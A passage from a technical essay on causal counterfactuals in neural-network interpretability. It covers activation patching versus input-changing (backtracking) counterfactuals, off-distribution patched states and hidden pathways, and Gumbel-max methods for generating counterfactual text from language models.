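A distributed interchange intervention does this by leaving the second coordinate at its base value. It also shows that the variables in an SCM needn't be individual neurons. Geiger and colleagues prove that any reversible change of coordinates gives an equivalent causal model, in which a hard intervention on a new coordinate corresponds to an edit of the old mechanisms. Researchers can therefore learn the coordinates from the network and test them by patching.

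Rotations may not be enough for every network. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, which a rotation can isolate. Geiger and colleagues don't assume this hypothesis, and their theory also allows nonlinear changes of coordinates. They regard the usefulness of any particular decomposition as an empirical hypothesis.

So the complaint applies to a fixed list of neurons, but not to SCMs in general. Researchers still have to make some choices before the analysis. Distributed alignment search looks for coordinates that match the variables of a given algorithm, so it can't find a variable that no researcher has thought of. In a causal space, a finding of no causal effect also depends on the chosen components, although *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* shows that an active effect remains whichever other components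 the model includes.

### Loops

The post's last objection concerns cycles, continuous time and the way information accumulates in the residual stream. A cycle in an SCM can leave the equations with no solution or with several. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a digit X is 6 when a true-or-false variable Y is true, and 0 when Y is false. If Y is true exactly when X is at most 5, no pair of values satisfies both equations. If Y is true exactly when X is greater than 5, there are two solutions, 6 with true and 0 with false. A counterfactual about such a model may therefore have no answer, or more than one.

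A single forward pass has no loops. A graph with one variable for the whole residual stream would have one, because attention heads read from the stream and write back to it. The loop disappears if the stream has a separate variable at each layer,

r₁ = r₀ + f₁(r₀),  r₂ = r₁ + f₂(r₁),

where r₀ is the stream at the start and f₁ and f₂ are what the first two layers add. The same applies when a language model reads its own earlier output, since every pass has its own variables. Continuous time raises a different problem. Between any two moments there is always another, so Park and colleagues point out that a variable may have no parents at all. A digital network runs in a finite number of steps, each of which has a definite predecessor.

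In a causal space, the modeller specifies the result of each intervention directly, so the space can include loops, as in the earlier example of students who skip a class if they know they will pass. For a neural network, though, the equations already determine the result of every intervention.

Loops can appear when researchers simplify a network. Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this with bubble sort, an algorithm that repeatedly goes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Starting from 3, 2, 1, the first pass gives 2, 1, 3 and the second gives 1, 2, 3. A model with a variable for each position after each pass has no loops. But if we merge the passes, one variable holds the full history of the first position and another holds that of the second. Each position's value after the second pass depends on the other's value after the first pass, so the two merged variables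 affect each other and form a loop.

Their definition of abstraction allows a cyclic high-level model only if the model has exactly one solution, rather than none or several, under every intervention that the alignment covers. This is because a feedforward network has exactly one solution under every intervention, and the translated solutions must match the high-level model's.

Loops matter more in deep equilibrium models, which compute their hidden state by solving an equation in which that state appears on both sides. A patch changes the equation, which may then have no solution or several. If it has several, a full description of the patched run has to include how the solver arrived at one of them.

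## Changing the input or overwriting the activation

So far, "had Z been 0" has mostly meant overwriting Z. The backtracking reading instead keeps every mechanism and changes the input. The two readings disagree about the example network's run on input 1:

| | A | Z | S | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Z overwritten with 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Input changed so that Z is 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

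Von Kügelgen and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with an example from Pearl that has almost the same structure. A court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal, two riflemen fire, and the prisoner dies. Suppose the first rifleman had not fired. If he disobeyed or his rifle jammed, the other rifleman would still have fired and the prisoner would still be dead. But if everybody follows orders, he can only have held his fire because the court gave no order, so the prisoner would be alive.

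### Lewis's small miracles

In a deterministic world, the laws of nature and the initial conditions fix everything that happens, so anything could have gone differently only if a law had been broken or the initial conditions had been different. David Lewis chose the first option. On his account, "if P were the case, Q would be the case" is true if Q holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which P holds. According to Schwarz's *Lewis on Counterfactuals, Similarity, and Morgenbesser's Coin*, the exact condition is that either P holds in no world, or some world with both P and Q is more similar to ours than any world with P but without Q.

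The answer then depends on what counts as similar. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, ranks the criteria. The most important is avoiding large, widespread violations of law, the second is matching as much of history as possible exactly, and the third is avoiding small, local violations. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. In Lewis's example, President Nixon has a button wired to a missile launcher. The closest worlds in which Nixon presses it match ours until shortly before the press, contain one small violation of law (a "miracle"), and then obey the usual laws, so the missiles launch. Avoiding the miracle would require a different past, which the ranking counts as a greater departure from our world.

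Overwriting Z in the example network is a miracle of this kind. It breaks the rule Z = A at one point, but A and S still match the actual run. Changing the input instead breaks no rule, but only Y still matches. Matching exactly matters more than avoiding small violations, so the overwritten run is closer to the actual run, and "had Z been 0, Y would have been 0" is true.

Pruss (2003) explains in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time* that backtracking counterfactuals are usually false on Lewis's analysis. If I dropped a glass now, it would hit the ground later, but the past would have been much the same. Elga objects in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that the analysis often fails to yield this asymmetry when applied to irreversible physical processes.

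That dispute doesn't affect patching. Pearl offered interventions as a replacement for Lewis's miracles. In a causal model without loops, a hard intervention can change only the variables downstream of it. This asymmetry comes from the direction of the equations, which in a neural network is the order of computation.

### Two copies with different noise

Pearl's counterfactuals keep the noise and change a mechanism. Von Kügelgen and colleagues do the reverse. They use two copies of the same unmodified model, one with the actual noise u and one with the counterfactual noise u\*. The modeller supplies a backtracking conditional, P_B(u\* | u), which specifies how probable each counterfactual setting is given the actual one. Together with the ordinary distribution of the noise, it gives a joint distribution over the two copies (the ingredient that turns a backtracking model into a counterfactual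 probability space):

P_B(u, u\*) = P(u) · P_B(u\* | u).

To work out what Y would have been had X been x, given some evidence about what actually happened:

1. Discard every pair (u, u\*) that conflicts with the evidence in the actual copy or with X\* = x in the counterfactual copy, and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.
2. For each u\*, add up the probabilities of the pairs that contain it. This gives the distribution of the counterfactual noise.
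3. Run the unmodified model on that noise and read off Y\*.

In the example network, the only noise is the choice of input. Suppose a fair coin makes this choice, and the counterfactual input differs from the actual one with probability 0.1. The (actual, counterfactual) input pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) then have probability 0.45 each, and the other two have 0.05 each. We observe that A is 1 and suppose that Z\* is 0. Only the pair (1, 0) is consistent with both, so its probability rises from 0.05 to 1. The counterfactual run has S\* = 0 and Y\* = 1. Replacing 0.1 with any other probability above 0 would give the same answer.

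The conditional matters when several changes could make the supposition true. Another of their examples, with the letters changed, is a model with three variables and three noise terms:

B = U_B,  C = B + U_C,  D = B + C + U_D.

We observe B = 1, C = 2 and D = 2, so the noise terms are 1, 1 and −1. The table shows some possible answers to what would have happened if C had been 3.

| How C comes to be 3 | B | D |
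|---|---|---|
| An intervention overwrites C | 1 | 3 |
| Only U_C changes | 1 | 3 |
| Only U_B changes | 2 | 4 |
| U_B and U_C each rise by 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

If the conditional is a normal distribution centred on the actual noise, with U_B and U_C equally likely to change, the last row is the most probable. If U_B is much more stable than U_C, the most probable outcome moves towards the second row. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest favouring noise close to the actual noise, but their definition also allows a conditional that does not depend on what actually happened.

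Backtracking gives no answer when a supposition contradicts the network's mechanisms. In the example network, Z and S both copy A, so step 1 would discard every pair for "had Z been 0 while S was 1". For such cases, von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch a combined framework that adds a switch to a variable. One position keeps the usual mechanism, and the others set the variable to a constant. One can then decide how readily the counterfactual world may depart from the mechanisms and from the actual noise.

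They also prove that backtracking counterfactuals depend only on the values that the variables take for each setting of the noise. Backtracking counterfactuals therefore cannot distinguish two models that have the same values but different mechanisms. The example network and the earlier variant whose output unit always returns 1 are such a pair, so only patching can distinguish them.

### Explaining outputs by changing inputs

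Most practical work on backtracking explains a model's output to the people it affects, and does not change the activations. It builds on a 2017 method by Sandra Wachter and colleagues, which searches for the smallest change to an input that would change the output. A bank might use it to tell a rejected applicant what would have got the loan approved. The method does not account for causal relations among the features, so it may produce a combination of values that rarely occurs.

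In *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) instead measure the size of a change in the noise. They train a generative network for each mechanism and assume it is invertible, so that the observed values determine the noise. One version of their method finds the most probable counterfactual, and another draws random samples.

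Their experiments include images of handwritten digits in which thicker strokes cause higher intensity. To make a digit more intense, backtracking also thickens the strokes, and the result looks like the other images in the dataset. Intervening on intensity leaves the thickness unchanged, which produces intense but unusually thin digits. The two readings agree when the goal is a thicker digit, because thickness has no causes in the model except its own noise.

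Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, object that a small change in the noise can still be a large change in the features. They therefore penalise both:

| Method | What it minimises | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter's | d(x, x\*) | The output changes as desired |
| Kladny and colleagues' | d(u, u\*) | The supposition is true |
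| Fatemi and colleagues' | d(x, x\*) + λ · d(u, u\*) | The output changes as desired |

Here x and x\* are the actual and counterfactual features, u and u\* are the corresponding noise, and d is a distance, which may differ between features and noise. At λ = 0 the third method reduces to Wachter's, and as λ grows it approaches Kladny and colleagues' method.

Fatemi and colleagues tested the methods on a simple loan model that classified a 24-year-old woman as high-risk when she asked to borrow $4,308 over 48 months. Wachter's method changed only the term, to 32.8 months. Minimising the change in the noise gave an age of 27.2, a loan of $2,727 and a term of 35.7 months. With λ = 1.2, the new method left the age unchanged and gave a loan of $3,736 over 33.3 months. They prefer this last answer partly because monthly repayments rise by only 25%, compared with 46% if only the term changes. Minimising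 the change in the noise does better on this measure, lowering repayments from about $90 to $76 a month, but the applicant would have to be three years older.

They also prove that, if the mechanisms are invertible, the interventional answer is always among the possible backtracking answers. The first two rows of the table for B, C and D are an example, because changing U_C has the same effect as overwriting C. The same doesn't hold inside a neural network, because Z has no noise of its own that could change it while S stays the same.

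### States that no input produces

When Z is 1 and S is 0, the output unit of the example network receives a combination that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Satchel Grant and colleagues, investigates how common such states are and when they matter.

Unnatural states are hard to avoid when patching individual coordinates. Suppose a layer has two units and its natural states fill a disc of radius r. The source state is at the rightmost point of the disc and the base state is at the top. Taking the horizontal coordinate from the source and the vertical coordinate from the base gives a point at distance r√2 from the centre, which is outside the disc. In general, patching individual coordinates always gives a natural state only if the natural states include every combination of the values each coordinate takes. If the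 set of natural states is also convex (without dents or holes), it must be a box aligned with the axes. In the example network, the natural states of Z and S are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0) are missing.

Grant and colleagues then measured the divergence for three common methods in language models with seven or eight billion parameters:

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the average difference in activations between two conditions.
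- **Sparse autoencoders** approximate each activation by a combination of a few learned features. The researchers compared these reconstructions with the original activations.
- **Boundless DAS** is a version of distributed alignment search.

Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, which treats each set of activations as a cloud of points. It is roughly the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. Two samples of natural activations also differ a little, so they used the distance between such samples as a baseline. All three methods produced distances above the baseline, even though such methods often change the output as intended. The researchers stress that this difference doesn't make the methods invalid.

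### Harmless and harmful divergence

Divergence has no effect if later layers discard it. If a layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then adding v to the state changes nothing, because W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to everything the network does after the patched layer. They say a change v is in the behavioural null-space if adding it to every state under consideration leaves the output the same. For example, if the rest of the network uses only the sign of a coordinate, a patch can combine values that never occur together and still leave the output the same, provided that sign doesn't change.

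Divergence can be harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states but affects behaviour under the intervention. In one of their examples, three ReLU units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. Each class, A and B, has two natural states, and the third unit is 0 on all four. Adding the mean difference between the classes to the class B states makes both scores positive, but in one case the whole score of 0.5 comes from the third unit. If we move this patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states, the third unit switches off and the score falls to 0. The patch therefore produced the expected answer through a unit that the network never uses to recognise class A.

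A patch can also appear harmless in every context tested but change the output in others. Grant and colleagues extend the same small network with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. After the patch, the network chooses class C once this number exceeds 0.75, but in a natural run it never does so below 1. A researcher who tested only contexts below 0.75 would miss the change. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and testing it in varied contexts. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) does both in a study of model merging. When its interventions go beyond the natural range, it interprets only the order of the effects, not their sizes.

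In the example network, the whole effect of patching Z passes through the ReLU units R₁ and R₂. These units are 0 on both inputs, so they count as hidden pathways. But the network does compute its output by comparing Z with S, and the patch reveals this. The same patch would be misleading evidence that changes in Z affect the output in ordinary use, because they never do.

Grant and colleagues likewise conclude that harm depends on the claim, which is a problem for automatic labels. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags patched activations that are unusually far from the natural distribution. It labels them pernicious if the patch has at least a tenth of the effect it could have had, and harmless otherwise. But a patch that works through the right mechanism can also have a large effect, so the label doesn't show whether the mechanism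 was the right one.

### Training patches to stay natural

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training objective of distributed alignment search. It penalises the distance between the patched state ĥ and a counterfactual latent vector h_CL, which is an average of natural states in which the high-level variables already have the intended values:

L_CL = ½ ‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL).

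The first term is small when the two vectors are close, and the second is small when they point in similar directions. The total penalty is L_DAS + ε · L_CL, where L_DAS measures wrong outputs and ε weights the new term, L_CL. In the language model, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

They also tried a modified penalty, which covers only the coordinates that carry the high-level variables, on a small network that sorts artificial activations into ten classes. The distance along the two relevant features was 0.007 after training on this penalty alone, compared with 0.032 after training on outputs alone. Accuracy was above 99% in both cases. The benefit was clearer when they learned the coordinates on one group of classes and tested them on another, where the modified penalty gave higher accuracy. Over 30 training runs, differences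 in divergence accounted for about 73% of the variation in this accuracy. All these runs used the same kind of artificial task, so the figure may not hold for language models.

The penalty reduces divergence of every kind, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026) examined this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways did nothing on the test prompts, so the models answered as before, but an intervention could switch them on. Liu and Chen then disabled the pathways to find which successful interventions had depended on them.

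Distance from the natural states was a poor guide to whether a success was genuine. In one task, the models had to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". On this task, Liu and Chen tested how often two standard distance measures ranked a success through a planted pathway as more unusual than a genuine success. Chance would give 50%, but the measures did this only 21% to 46% of the time, so the successes through planted pathways were typically closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push through a planted pathway is enough to change the answer.

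Their own test restricts each unit after the patch to its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The test gave the right ranking in 82% to 100% of comparisons when the pathways pushed single units outside their usual range. It was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

Searching for the best intervention makes the problem worse. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of the successes that distributed alignment search found depended mainly on the planted pathways when these were of the more visible kind. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5%. But when the researchers barred the search from the part of the activations that normally carries the answer, almost all its remaining successes relied on planted pathways despite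 the penalty.

These experiments show what can happen when hidden pathways exist, but they don't measure how common such pathways are. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions relied on units outside their natural range. The main exception was a restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B, where the figure was about 30% on a grammar task. The low figures are evidence only against pathways that the test can detect. When pathways were planted, the test caught 80% to 94% of the cases that pushed units out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that relied on unusual combinations.

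### Which reading explains the network

Overwriting Z shows what Z does while the rest of the run stays the same, whereas changing the input shows how the network behaves when Z varies as it normally would. In the example network, the output depends on Z when Z is overwritten, but not when Z varies through changes to the input.

Someone who wants to know what a component contributes has good reason to overwrite it. Z and S always change together in ordinary runs, so backtracking can't separate their roles. A supporter of patching can also say that the experiment is meant to produce unusual states, just as an engineer who disconnects one of two redundant cables doesn't expect the machine to be in its normal state.

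The case for backtracking is that an explanation should describe what the network does on inputs it could actually receive. If Z = 0 and S = 1 never occur together, the network's response to them may be an accident of training that plays no part in its behaviour on inputs it could receive. Backtracking also suits questions about how a result came about, such as which features of an application led to a refusal. Psychologists have found that people also tend to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event, but that most don't when asked about its effects. Von Kügelgen and colleagues regard the two readings as complementary.

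Many claims about circuits need evidence from both changing the input and overwriting the activation. For example, "This component detects repeated names, and the model uses it to choose the next word" describes both a component's role and the model's ordinary behaviour. Patching can test the role, but the patched state should be one that the network could reach on some input. Similar base and source prompts help because they limit how far a patch can move the activations and usually reduce interaction effects. The penalty of Grant and colleagues goes further by using states from natural runs as targets. In effect, it trains an intervention to resemble a backtracking counterfactual in which the intended variable changes and the others stay the same.

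That requires an input on which the variables have the intended values. The dataset for the language model contained few suitable examples, so Grant and colleagues had to generate a new prompt for each intervention. For the example network, nobody could generate such an input, so a researcher has to choose between isolating Z from S and keeping the network in a natural state.

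## Counterfactuals for sampled text

A patched network gives one output for each input, but a language model's text also depends on chance. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token, and a separate program, the sampler, picks one at random. The network then computes new probabilities from the text with that token added. If someone edits the model and runs it again on the same prompt, the text will probably change even if the edit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the sampler makes new random choices. To ask what a particular text would have been had the model been edited, we have to decide which random choices the original and counterfactual texts share.

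### Two tokens and one edit

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B. The original model gives A a probability of 0.6, and the edited model gives it 0.7. Many joint distributions of the two models' sampled tokens fit these numbers, including the following three.

| Original model picks | Edited model picks | Independent choices | Choices agree as often as possible | Choices differ as often as possible |
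|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.42 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A | B | 0.18 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | A | 0.28 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | B | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0 |

We could not learn which column is right by running each model separately, however many times we ran them. But when the original model picked A, the probability that the edited model would also have picked A is 70% if the choices are independent, 100% if they agree as often as possible, and 50% if they differ as often as possible.

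A simple sampler can produce either extreme. It draws a number u uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the original model picks A when u is below 0.6. If the edited model picks A when u is below 0.7, every draw that originally gave A still does. If it picks A when u is above 0.3, it also picks A 70% of the time, but only half of the draws that originally gave A still do.

### The Gumbel-max construction

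Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed one particular sampler as the causal mechanism for random choices. They were working on medicine, and wanted to know whether patients who died in a simulation of intensive care would have lived under a treatment policy that a computer had learned. Their proposal uses the Gumbel-max trick, an established way of sampling from a list of probabilities:

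1. For each token i, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute the Gumbel noise gᵢ = −log(−log u).
2. Add the noise to the logarithm of the token's probability pᵢ.
3. Pick the token with the highest total, log pᵢ + gᵢ.

Because the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, each token is selected with exactly the probability the model assigns it. All the randomness is in the noise, and everything else is deterministic, as in an SCM. To find the counterfactual token, we keep the noise and replace the probabilities with those of the edited model. For example, suppose the noise is 0.2 for token A and 0.5 for token B.

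| | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.51 + 0.2 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.5 = −0.42 | A |
| Edited model | −0.36 + 0.2 = −0.16 | −1.20 + 0.5 = −0.70 | A |

Often we have only the text and not the noise. We then have to infer the noise, which is the abduction step in Pearl's recipe. One way is to draw noise repeatedly and discard every draw that would have produced a different token, but this takes very long when the observed token was improbable. A faster method works backwards from the winner:

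1. Draw the winning total from the standard Gumbel distribution. (Its distribution is the same whichever token won.)
2. For every other token, draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the token's log-probability and cut off at the winning total.
3. Subtract each token's log-probability from its total to get its noise.

Suppose the original model picked B. Then B's noise exceeded A's by at least log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. For the edited model to pick B as well, the difference must be at least log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This is true in 0.3/0.4 = 75% of these cases, so the counterfactual token is B with probability 75% and A with probability 25%. These are the proportions in the column where the choices agree as often as possible.

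### Counterfactual stability

Oberst and Sontag chose this mechanism because it satisfies a condition they call counterfactual stability. Let p be the probabilities before a change and p′ those after it, and suppose that option i was chosen. If

p′ᵢ / pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ / pⱼ,

then the counterfactual choice cannot be j. An option can therefore lose its place only to one whose probability has grown by a larger factor. In the two-token example, the edit multiplies the probability of A by 0.7/0.6 ≈ 1.17 and that of B by 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If the original model picked A, the edited model must keep it. Gumbel-max complies because the noise stays the same while A's log-probability rises and B's falls.

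Other samplers can violate the condition. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes, whose probabilities change as follows:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose the sampler lays the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the one in which a random number falls. If outcome 2 occurred, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. With the outcomes in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the counterfactual outcome is 3, even though 3 has become less likely and 2 has not. With the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the counterfactual outcome is 4. The order is arbitrary and doesn't affect the probabilities.

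Stability rules out outcome 3 here, but it doesn't determine how often outcome 2 should stay. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, derived the probability that Gumbel-max picks option i both times:

1 / (1 + Σ max(pⱼ/pᵢ, p′ⱼ/p′ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all the other options. For outcome 2, this is 1/(1 + 1 + 1.2 + 2) ≈ 0.19. Outcome 2 occurs with probability 0.25, so it stays in about 77% of cases and changes to outcome 4 in the rest. Another coupling could keep it every time, since its probability hasn't changed. Lorberbom and colleagues show that Gumbel-max makes the choices agree as often as possible when there are two options, but not always when there are more. They also prove that no single sampler with shared noise can achieve this for every pair of distributions over three options.

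### Testing edits for side effects

In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) applied the construction to whole texts. Their algorithm, hindsight Gumbel sampling, infers the noise at each position of an existing text and reuses it at the same position when the edited model generates the new text. If the new text is longer than the original, the extra positions get fresh noise.

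They used it to test whether common ways of changing a model affect text that has nothing to do with the change. The models were GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, and the changes were of three kinds:

- **Knowledge editing** with a method called MEMIT, which adjusts some of the weights to replace a fact. One edit moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and another moved koalas from Australia to New Zealand.
- **Steering**, which alters activations while the model runs. One version was meant to make the model more truthful, and another made its activations on biographies of men resemble those on biographies of women.
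- **Instruction tuning**, which is further training on examples of following instructions.

For each pair of models, the original model generated 500 sentences, each continuing the first five words of a random Wikipedia sentence. An edit about the Louvre should rarely affect such text, but the counterfactual texts differed from the originals. Even for MEMIT, the most precise method, the normalised edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, relative to their length) was 10–15%. In one counterfactual for instruction tuning, an Egyptian weightlifter became an Egyptian squash player.

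An edit that left every probability unchanged would give a distance of 0, because the same noise would produce the same choices. A positive distance is therefore good evidence that the edit altered probabilities on unrelated text. The size of the distance is harder to interpret. One changed token changes the context for all later ones, so a small change in probabilities can lead to a very different text. Inserting a token also shifts everything after it, so noise inferred for one token is used to choose another.

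A second experiment started from 75 texts that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed the Louvre in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. Other details also changed. In one text, the museum's founder changed from a Bernard le Gendre to a Pope Hadrian, and the date moved back by 200 years. The 45.4% probably overstates how often the edit would fail with fresh noise, because the noise was inferred from texts that all mentioned Paris and therefore makes Paris more likely.

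### Changing a word in the output

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) independently use the same mechanism to change part of a text instead of the model. They replace a word the model has already written, then let the model continue with the original noise. They store the state of the random number generator at each step, so they can recreate the noise exactly instead of inferring it.

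In one example, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island but loses its treasure. The researchers changed the name in the first sentence to Maeve. With fresh noise, the story soon diverged from the original. With the original noise, it followed the first version almost word for word until the captain reached the island, where Maeve wished for her lost love to return, and he did. The name therefore affected the model's probabilities enough to change the ending.

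A larger test used answers to 2,000 questions, with two word replacements for each answer. In both models tested, reusing the noise gave continuations closer to the originals than fresh noise did. This was also true when sampling was limited to the most probable tokens, as it is in many deployed models. Stability is not guaranteed in that case, since a previously excluded token can enter the list and be selected.

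Chatzi and colleagues also looked for bias by having models generate fictional census records, changing a person's sex or race, and regenerating the rest of the record. In Llama 3's records, most men would have had the same or a lower income had they been women, and most women would have had the same or a higher income had they been men. This pattern wasn't visible in the original records, because the median income was the same for both sexes. Fresh noise would be enough to estimate the average change in income, but the share of people whose income would have stayed the same depends on how the sampler reuses the noise.

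### Comparing models and rewriting essays

Shared noise can also make comparisons between models cheaper. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, begin with two identical copies of a model. With separate noise, one copy may answer a question correctly and the other incorrectly, so it takes many samples to establish that they are equally good. With shared noise, their answers always match. For scores R and R′ of any two models,

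variance of R − R′ with separate noise = variance with shared noise + 2 · Cov(R, R′),

where the covariance is the one under shared noise. If the models tend to succeed on the same draws, the covariance is positive and the comparison needs fewer samples. In tests on several benchmarks, the saving was up to 75%.

The average difference in scores is the same whether the models share noise or use separate noise. But when a judge picks the better of two answers, the result depends on which answers are paired. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that the ranking of three or more models can then differ between shared and separate noise, even with unlimited samples.

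In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) treat human-written text, such as a student's essay, as if a language model had produced it. They infer the noise and reuse it with a prompt that asks for a better essay, so that students see an improved version of their own work instead of someone else's. A setting β multiplies the reused noise. In their fully trained system, reusing the noise this way raised the similarity of rewritten summaries to the originals from 0.324 to 0.391 on a scale from 0 to 1, while agreement with the intended score fell slightly, from 0.688 to 0.668. If β isn't 1, the new text no longer follows the model's own probabilities, so it is not strictly a counterfactual in Pearl's sense.

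Recent work on agents, which are language models that take actions, includes both approaches. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) reuses Gumbel noise to estimate what an agent would have done if the user had asked for something else. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) changes one step of an agent's run and reruns the later steps with fresh randomness. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of outcomes without any assumption about noise, but it does not determine what would have happened in the original run.

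### Whether the noise model is a convention

Any sampler with the right probabilities fits every observation and experiment equally well, and Oberst and Sontag admit that there is "no way to distinguish between these mechanisms with data". A critic can therefore argue that a counterfactual text reflects the researcher's choice of sampler as much as it reflects the model.

Counterfactual stability narrows the choice of mechanism, but *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) shows that Gumbel-max is not the only one that satisfies it. The paper also questions whether the condition is always appropriate. In its example, the probabilities of a bad, better and best outcome are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. If doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse off, a patient who had the "better" outcome without treatment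 could not have had the "bad" one with it. Stability still allows the bad outcome for this patient, because the treatment lowers the probability of "better" but not that of "bad". Gumbel-max gives the bad outcome a probability of about 6% in this case.

Haugh and Singal therefore calculate the range of answers across all possible mechanisms, optionally with added conditions such as stability. In the two-token example, the probability of keeping A ranges from 50% to 100% without added conditions. Lorberbom and colleagues instead select a mechanism for a purpose, such as estimating a treatment effect with as little variance as possible.

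Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel noise with a theory of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. In this theory, each option has a fixed score, independent noise from a single distribution is added to each score, and the option with the highest total is chosen. With more than two options and a language model's usual scores, only Gumbel noise gives the model's probabilities. The mechanism is therefore unique only if one accepts Thurstone's theory. They describe their reliance on the theory as mainly an appeal to precedent.

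There is a better reply when the text comes from a known program, because one can read the sampler's code. According to Corvelo Benz and colleagues, the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, implements Gumbel-max. For a model that uses this sampler, Gumbel-max describes how the text was generated. The critic's point still has some force, because two companies could run the same model with different samplers and get different counterfactuals, even though no user could tell their products apart. The reply also fails for human writing. McNichols and colleagues acknowledge that their noise model is a choice and that real students plan and revise instead of writing one token after another.

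### Keeping the meaning instead of the words

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection. Reusing the noise favours the token that the model originally picked, even if that token means something else in the new situation. In the paper's example, an agent in an adventure game sees a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, the agent meets a lion and option 2 is to confront it, so reusing the noise favours confronting the lion. The table adds invented probabilities to this example.

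| Option | Meaning with the bear | Probability | Meaning with the lion | Probability with fresh noise | Probability with reused noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Face it | 0.2 | Cautious | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 2 | Hide | 0.5 | Face it | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | Run away | 0.3 | Cautious | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Because the agent hid from the bear, it becomes twice as likely to confront the lion in the counterfactual. The sampling noise is attached to the symbol "2", so the agent is more likely to repeat that number even though it meant hiding from the bear and now means confronting the lion.

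Pona and colleagues add a variable for the meaning of an action, here whether it is cautious, and apply the counterfactual recipe to that variable:

1. Infer the noise behind the observed meaning, without using the exact words.
2. Use this noise to find how probable each meaning is in the new situation.
3. Choose among the actions that fit the resulting meaning, according to their ordinary probabilities.

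In the example, the agent is cautious with probability 0.8 in both situations. If we apply Gumbel-max to the meaning, the agent stays cautious and picks option 1 or option 3 with equal probability. The method requires many samples from the model but no access to its internal values.

They compared this with the method of Ravfogel and colleagues on two tasks. In one, GPT2-XL wrote short biographies before and after the researchers steered it towards female subjects. In the other, models continued Reddit comments after the researchers changed the last token of the prompt. Either a classifier identified the profession or emotion in each text, or another language model sorted the texts into groups it had devised. The table shows how often the most probable meaning of the counterfactual differed from that of the original.

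| Task | Model | Meaning | Reused token noise | Abstract counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | GPT2-XL | Profession | 40% | 4% |
| Biographies | GPT2-XL | Groups found by a model | 38% | 12% |
| Comments | GPT2-XL | Emotion | 32% | 2% |
| Comments | GPT2-XL | Groups found by a model | 54% | 27% |
| Comments | Llama-3.2-1B | Emotion | 37% | 5% |
| Comments | Llama-3.2-1B | Groups found by a model | 67% | 41% |

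The steering still worked, since both methods gave similar proportions of male and female pronouns. But the measure scores the property that the new method is designed to preserve, so the results show that the method keeps the chosen meaning but not that its answers are closer to what the model would have written.

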